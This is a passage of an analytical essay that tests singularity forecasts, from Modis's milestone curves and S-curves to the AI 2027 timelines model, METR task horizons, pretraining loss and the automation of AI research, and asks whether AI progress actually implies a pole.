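Modis's exponential fit of 2002, with its pole around 2020, has also come due. It predicted that the next three intervals between milestones would be 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years. In 2012 Modis published slightly later dates, putting the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be a milestone every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year after that.

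In January 2020, Modis reported that none of the first three milestones predicted by the exponential curve had appeared, and took this as confirmation that there would be no singularity. He had never believed the exponential and wanted to reject it. The logistic curve he preferred put the next milestone around 2033 and the one after in 2078. In 2020 he thought the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

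Modis then changed his list of milestones. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI as a milestone that has already happened, comparable in importance to the Internet, and in his 2026 paper he dates it to 2023. The next milestone is now due around 2050.

Counting AI as a milestone is defensible, and a forecaster should update when something important happens. But counting it changes how accurate both curves look. The wait after 1995 becomes 28 years, while the exponential predicted about 13 and the logistic 38. The logistic was closer, off by a factor of 1.4 compared with 2.1 for the exponential, but the milestone came ten years earlier than it predicted. Change was also still speeding up by Modis's own measure, since the previous wait was about 45 years.

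Hawkins's equation for "mindsteps" put the next one in 2021, after a wait of 95 years. If AI in 2023 counts as a mindstep, he was two years out, which would make his forecast the closest of the three. This is weak evidence for his equation, because he based it on four intervals and left later readers to decide what a mindstep was.

### Choosing the event after the date

The fourteenth milestone on Modis's 2026 list is a single entry, "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media." In 2012, someone told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. He argued then that nothing since 2000 was an obvious candidate, whereas the Internet's importance had been clear as it spread.

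If he had accepted the suggestion and dated social media to 2008, the exponential's first prediction would have come true almost exactly. A sympathetic compiler could also count gene editing and the deep learning boom as the milestones predicted for 2015 and 2018, allowing a few years either way. The logistic can be made to fit just as easily. A historian in 2060 might decide that the AI milestone was really the period when AI transformed the economy, and date it to 2033.

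All of these choices are defensible and can be made honestly, but they determine whether the forecast succeeded, and people make them after they know the forecast. A miss in 2018 shows that Modis didn't see a milestone that year. That is some evidence against the exponential, because infinite change would have been hard to overlook, and a good reason to reject a pole in 2020 or 2022. It is much weaker evidence about the logistic, which predicts ordinary-looking waits of several decades.

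Some statements in the newer forecast are also less about technology than they seem, and nobody can check them by studying what AI does. Modis defines the complexity a milestone adds by the time until the next one, so that a shorter gap means more complexity. His expectation that AI will add more complexity than the Internet did means only that the next milestone should come less than 28 years after 2023. He expects the 2050 milestone to add less complexity than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, which implies a further milestone between about 2077 and 2096.

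In an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, Modis conceded that fading memory of older events alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern in his milestones, in which case neither curve is a basis for forecasting.

### How S-curves did on things people can count

The logistic is easier to justify as a forecasting tool when the data are counts. The same chapter gives several examples, with mixed results.

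The best of these predictions concerns AIDS in the United States. Modis fitted an S-curve to deaths up to 1988, when many forecasts were catastrophic. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths by the late 1990s. The figures for the following years stayed close to it, and the share stopped rising around 1995. The share then fell as treatment improved, which the curve did not predict. This was a real forecast of a slowdown, tested against a quantity that nobody could redefine afterwards.

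Modis's forecast for the Internet was less accurate. He wrote that use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and should not rise much above 67% in the European Union. Use has since passed 90% in both. He allowed that a new S-curve might begin after a decade or so of slow growth. That makes the method hard to refute, because any renewed growth can count as the next S-curve.

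Forecasts of world population depend heavily on the period used to fit them. Modis's S-curve fitted to data from 1900–2009 levels off during this century, and his 2026 paper puts the population at around 9 billion by 2040. His S-curve fitted to two thousand years of data has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. He gives that ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75%, but even the bottom of the range is nearly fifty times the 9 billion forecast. Fitting an S-curve before growth has visibly slowed gives very little evidence of where growth will stop, much as fitting a hyperbola gives little evidence of whether its pole is real.

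Rejecting the pole therefore doesn't establish the logistic curve. It is safe to predict that growth in almost any physical quantity will eventually slow. Modis made the much stronger claim that growth had just peaked, and he has had to move the date of that peak.

### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

Sealing a forecast prevents some of this. Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich sealed forecasts for markets before the same method was used at Axial Seamount. Its Financial Bubble Experiment began in November 2009 with forecasts for three assets and added a fourth that December. The group published a digital fingerprint of each document and promised to release the text about six months later. Keeping the text secret until then kept traders from reacting to the forecast and changing the result.

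The experiment's two hypotheses were that people can identify a bubble while it is still growing and that they can forecast a range of dates for its end more reliably than chance. It was based on the log-periodic model later used at Axial Seamount.

Market prices are a much better record than a list of milestones, but we still need to define the end of a bubble. In Sornette's theory, a bubble can end in a crash, a slow decline or a change to slower growth. If all three count, many date ranges will contain something that looks like an ending. For a fair test, we have to fix the definition beforehand and compare the forecasts with ranges of the same length placed at random on similar assets. We also need many more than four cases, because if each range had a 50% chance of containing an ending anyway, all four forecasts would succeed by luck one time in sixteen.

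Even a good record of forecasting bubbles would not transfer easily to history. Bubbles recur, so a team can make a hundred forecasts and count the failures, but there is only one technological history, and its next milestone may be decades away.

### Dates still pending

Several of the fitted dates lie ahead, most of them without any agreed test.

| Date | Forecast | What would count as a hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
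| 2027 | Pole of Korotayev's curve for Panov's list | Several revolutions of Panov's rank within the final year |
| 2029 | Pole of Korotayev's curve for Modis's list | Milestones of Modis's rank about a year apart by late 2027, then months apart |
| 2030 | Yakovenko's population peak | World Bank figures that peak near 8.23 billion and then fall |
| 2033 | Modis's logistic of 2002 | A new milestone, unless AI has already used up the prediction |
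| About 2040 | Schmidhuber's halving intervals | Breakthroughs around 2028, 2034 and 2037 that rank with the World Wide Web |
| About 2050 | Modis's newer logistic | A cluster in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing, with nothing of equal rank much earlier |

Some of these predictions can be checked before the final date, because a curve with a pole also predicts the events leading up to it. On Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, the wait after a milestone in year *t* is (2029 − *t*)/2.054 years. Starting from 1995, this gives milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026. Modis counts one milestone in that period. Unless the other three are recognized in hindsight, the curve has already failed, as the population curve had long before its final date of November 2026.

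Korotayev would not be surprised, since he interprets the pole as an inflection after which change slows down. His prediction is different and much harder to test. If the milestones after 2029 come decades apart, nobody will be able to establish that the intervals are growing until at least the 2050s. A slowdown would also be weak evidence for his interpretation, because people would expect one even if the curve had only ever described the choice of events.

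Schmidhuber's date is easier to check before it arrives, because halving the intervals from 1990 gives a breakthrough in 2015 and another in 2027 or 2028. The first date has passed, but candidates are so easy to find in AI research from that period that finding one is weak evidence for the prediction. For the second, someone could still specify in advance which kinds of achievement would qualify, who will judge them, and how many occurred in the previous twenty years. A judge could use that count to estimate how likely a qualifying achievement would be around the predicted date if the rate of breakthroughs had not changed.

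## Shrinking doubling times in AI progress

Forecasters can treat each doubling of a quantity, such as world population, as an event, so they don't have to decide which breakthroughs count. The intervals between events are then the doubling times, which now seem to be getting shorter for several measures of AI progress.

If the doubling time is constant, the events are evenly spaced and there is no pole. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the interval ratio is 0.9, and the time to the pole is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the next doubling time. With a next doubling of 4.5 months, the pole is 45 months away. It would be 90 months away if each doubling took 5% less time, and 30 months away if each took 15% less.

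Each doubling takes a tenth of the time left before the pole, so the quantity grows in proportion to 1/(*T\** − *t*)^6.6, where 6.6 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. Because this exponent is large, the curve looks much like ordinary exponential growth until fairly close to the pole.

### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known forecast with such a curve is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The forecast estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

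One of the forecast's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length, or time horizon, at which a model's success rate falls to a given level. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people an hour. The forecast starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

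Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The table applies each assumption to Lifland's median requirement, a horizon of ten working years, which is 16.3 doublings away. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI's help with AI research.

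| Each doubling takes | Time to reach ten working years | Date | Pole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% more time than the last | 168 months | March 2039 | None |
| The same time | 73 months | April 2031 | None |
| 10% less time than the last | 37 months | April 2028 | December 2028 |

When a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the forecast depends surprisingly little on how good AI is at the start. If the horizon in March 2025 had been one second instead of 15 minutes, the superhuman coder would arrive 44 months later with a constant doubling time, but only five months later if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The second delay is so short because every horizon, however long, arrives before December 2028. Lifland answers that anyone who enters a much shorter starting horizon should also lower the probability of shrinking doubling times, since the case for them is stronger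 at long horizons.

Much of the blogger titotal's detailed critique of the model concerned the lack of justification for this curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*. Its author had also distrusted the curve and set its probability to about zero when running the code.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for the curve. The first was that METR had found a faster doubling time for recent models, though from few data points. The second was that people find the step from one-month to two-month tasks easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because planning skills that work for a month mostly work for two. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether this holds for AI. Neither reason implies that the percentage is 10%, or that it stays the same at every doubling.

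An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. If a model's success rate stopped falling as tasks got longer, its horizon would be infinite by definition, even if it worked no better than a competent engineer. The time horizon could therefore become infinite at a finite date without there being a singularity in any larger sense.

In May 2025, Lifland revised the model in response to criticism, which moved this method's median date from August 2027 to February 2029. Better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months. Letting the shrinkage begin at different horizons, instead of deciding at the start of each simulation whether it would happen, added five months. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives a median of November 2029 with all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson.

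Their other method, which estimates how long AI will take to get from good benchmark scores to real engineering work, had a separate error. Its code overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way, in one example using a speed-up of 3.06 instead of 1.87. Correcting the error would have moved the median by about nine months.

In December the group replaced both methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the April model had. titotal was right about the curve, but the later date came mainly from better modelling of automated research. The new model still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before.

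### Task horizons, from seconds to a work week

METR's horizons are usually quoted at a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows them growing from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR updated its chart in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

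It is less clear that the doubling time is still shrinking. METR's first report estimated a doubling time of 7 months for models from 2019 to 2025, and 3.5 months for those from 2024 on. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the second estimate used only six data points, but a later update with more models again gave about 3.5 months. The evidence that the doubling time fell around 2024 is therefore fairly good, but the estimate has hardly changed since then.

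The estimated doubling time also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR revised its task suite in January 2026. That 21% drop, which came from the change in tasks, is slightly more than two successive 10% reductions on the AI 2027 curve. The new estimate was still within the old one's uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days.

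Doubling times calculated from individual models are even less reliable. In the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every three months. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's horizon is fixed at 3 hours, the doubling time could be anywhere from about six weeks to eight months. The range is so wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show its limit.

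The problem remains. METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

The AI 2027 curves can be compared only roughly with the latest figure. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the best models have a 50% horizon of a 40-hour work week, their 80% horizon is about 8 hours. For November 2026, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months predicts an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours, while doubling times that each shrink by 10% predict 12 hours. The 8-hour estimate is between the two predictions.

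The latest doubling time doesn't show whether doubling times are shrinking either. On the shrinking curve, it would average 3.6 months between March 2025 and November 2026, exactly METR's latest figure. But a constant 3.5 months, which METR had already measured for models from 2024 on, fits just as well. The curves diverge quickly after that. By November 2027, the constant one gives an 80% horizon of about 35 hours and the shrinking one about 880 hours, so another year of data could rule out at least one of them if METR can build tasks that long.

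*I underestimated AI capabilities again* made a more conventional forecast for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours, but the paper raised its median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40, because progress might have sped up. AI has since reached a horizon of about one 40-hour work week, which matches the 80th percentile and is about twice what the long-run trend implied. This is good evidence that growth has been faster since 2024, but faster growth doesn't require a pole.

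### One change of slope or many?

A trend's doubling time can shorten once and then stay constant. On a logarithmic chart, this looks like two straight lines that meet at a bend, and neither line reaches infinity at a finite date.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a plausible cause for such a bend. AI companies first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks. While horizons were growing faster, the companies were rapidly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning toward the scale of pretraining. If reinforcement learning stops catching up, growth returns to its earlier pace, and later horizons arrive less than a year sooner than they would have without the speedup.

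*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* set out to check whether two segments fit METR's data better than one. A commenter objected that the extra constant always improves the fit. The comparison therefore needs a penalty for added parameters, such as AIC or BIC.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress. On three, progress sped up at around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, which indicates a steady pace. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not concentrated on such conditions. If so, progress sped up only on the kinds of task that companies were training for.

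The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rates of its parts do not. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The doubling times are 7.2, 5.4 and 4.0 months, each about a quarter shorter than the last. A forecaster could easily extrapolate this trend to a date at which revenue becomes infinite.

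But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, about 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved closer to Anthropic's. A 10-fold annual increase is a doubling time of 3.6 months, so if both companies keep to their own trends, the combined doubling time will fall toward 3.6 months but not below it. It could fall further only if one of the companies sped up.

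### Five series and one date

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, the deliberately absurd forecast that took its date from a single series, also shows why a search for a shared pole can fail. Its five series were:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
- the intervals between major model releases
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour
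- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot

The fitted curve was *k*/(*T\** − *t*) + *c*, with a separate *k* and *c* for each series.

The joint fit had no best date because a hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost a straight line. If *T\** is large compared with *t*, then

*k*/(*T\** − *t*) ≈ *k*/*T\** + (*k*/*T\**²) × *t*

The first term is a constant, which *c* can cancel, and the second rises linearly with time. The fitted curve therefore approaches a straight line as the pole moves later, so for any series that is nearly straight, the best-fitting pole will be the latest date the search allows.

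Only the count of papers using the word "emergent" gave a finite date, in 2034, so the countdown on the page depends entirely on that count. The count can rise because the word is fashionable or because there are more AI papers overall. As a share of all AI papers, it could never exceed 100%.

The fits don't establish that machines are improving at a constant rate. The blogger jokes that they are, while people panic at an accelerating rate, and the panic may be real. But MMLU scores can't pass 100%, so they must flatten however good the models become. The blogger took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The release intervals also depend on the number of companies. Three companies that each release one model a year produce a release every four months on average, even if none of them has become faster.

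### Pretraining loss and capability indexes

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, measures models by pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which can't saturate the way an exam does. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 scores about 0.91. The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76.

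Most of the recent fall in loss came suddenly. The commentator Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 on. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

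The acceleration is large, but the factor of seven is partly due to how little progress came before it. Nearly all of the earlier fall came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the chart is an artifact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but says OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small.

A falling loss can't have a pole in the usual sense, because it has a floor. That floor is above zero, since a loss of zero would mean predicting every piece of code with certainty, so a straight line through the recent points can't hold all the way to zero. The floor's exact value is unknown, which makes it impossible to say how fast models are approaching it or whether the remaining avoidable loss is halving faster and faster. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15. That is 16% of GPT-4's avoidable loss if the floor is zero, about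 half if the floor is 0.6, and more than two-thirds if it is 0.7.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared it with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic Responds to OpenAI's 'AI Speed Limit' Proposal") gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
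| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while pretraining loss barely changed, because reinforcement learning improves a model without lowering that loss.

Benchmark scores and task horizons began rising faster when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. Improvement in the loss sped up in 2026. If one self-reinforcing process had been driving everything toward a pole (a date at which the rate of progress becomes infinite), all three measures would probably have sped up at about the same time. Their timing looks more like two separate improvements, one after the other. A series of such improvements can keep progress accelerating for years without implying a pole.

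Epoch's own index also rose above its earlier trend in November 2026. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. According to that month's *Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. The acceleration is clearer in Anthropic's internal data. After spending eleven weeks at the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

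This estimate, too, relies on a handful of recent models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos instead of a faster trend. The case for a faster trend is stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that finished training between July and October. METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic Has Not Put the Brakes on AI"). Either would make the ratio too high.

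Even if the 1.9 figure is correct, it is the ratio of two slopes, and a straight line never reaches infinity at a finite date, however steep it is. The same would be true if the pace doubled again every year from now on, because that is double exponential growth. For a singularity, the doublings of the pace would themselves have to come closer and closer together.

### Benchmarks that fall ever faster

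A common sign of acceleration is that models now master new tests soon after researchers release them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a chart of benchmark scores on which AI systems saturate, or learn to ace, recent tests very quickly.

A list of benchmark saturation times is right-truncated if it leaves out benchmarks that models have not yet beaten. In December 2026, such a list can include a benchmark from January 2025 only if models beat it in under two years, while one from 2015 could have taken up to eleven. A fair comparison would count how many of each year's benchmarks, including the forgotten ones, were beaten within a fixed period, such as two years.

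How long a benchmark lasts also depends on how hard its designers make it. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, without any acceleration. A test with tasks 1,000 times as long as current models can manage will last about 40 months, while one with tasks eight times as long will last a year. Designers who can't afford to write and time very long tasks will release tests closer to what models can already do, and models will solve those tests sooner. METR's horizon avoids some of this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, but the problem remains at the top of the scale, where there are few tasks left.

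Saturation may still have sped up. Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024, so a test that starts out equally far beyond current models' abilities should now be saturated sooner. But the time to saturation depends on both the speed of progress and the difficulty of the test, so it is a poor basis for predicting the date of a singularity.

### AI that does AI research

A forecaster who expects acceleration to continue needs a cause, and the most plausible one is that AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Whether this produces a pole depends on how strong the effect is. In May 2025, Lifland assumed that each doubling of the total research ever done brings the same amount of progress. Call that amount one step, and suppose that each step makes research *s* times as fast. The next step then needs twice as much research as the last, done *s* times as fast, so

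interval ratio = 2/*s*

If *s* is below 2, each step takes longer than the one before, even with AI's help. If *s* is above 2, the steps shrink geometrically and there is a pole. An *s* of 2.2 makes each step about 0.9 times as long as the one before, as in the AI 2027 curve, although Lifland and Jurkovic meant their 10% reduction to apply before any help from AI.

There is now direct evidence of the effect. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and is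 confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

These numbers can't simply be extended either. If Claude's share of research had kept growing by the same factor, it would have passed 100% in November. Success rates are also capped at 100%. Such figures are useful because they show how much of the work still depends on people, and therefore how much AI could still speed up.

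If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, OpenAI's figures imply a 50% time horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The doubling time is therefore about five months, though this estimate uses only two task lengths. That is longer than METR's 3.6 months, and the October horizon is far below a work week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success. It finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers.

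METR has found the same kind of gap. According to its *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. Reports from staff probably err in the other direction. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

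The cause also differs between companies, or at least between measures. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a flood of pretraining discoveries is conceivable as soon as 2027, by analogy with what happened in mathematics. But he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and computing power.

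Progress at Anthropic sped up over the past year, so *s* in the formula was apparently above 2 when staff and computing power are included. For a pole to occur, *s* would have to stay above 2 at every later step, and AI would have to supply nearly all of the increase, because no company can keep speeding up its hiring or chip installation forever. A minimum time for training or testing a model would also prevent a pole.

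METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the investigation and is not confident. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a road map", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

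The evidence supports forecasting continued fast progress for about the next year much better than it supports any date for full automation. Todd, quoted by Zvi, extends Anthropic's data and forecasts that its research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used an eight-parameter model to forecast 99% automation in about 2032. Kwa's forecast came before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, and Todd's assumes that the last and hardest parts of research will be automated about as quickly as the first.
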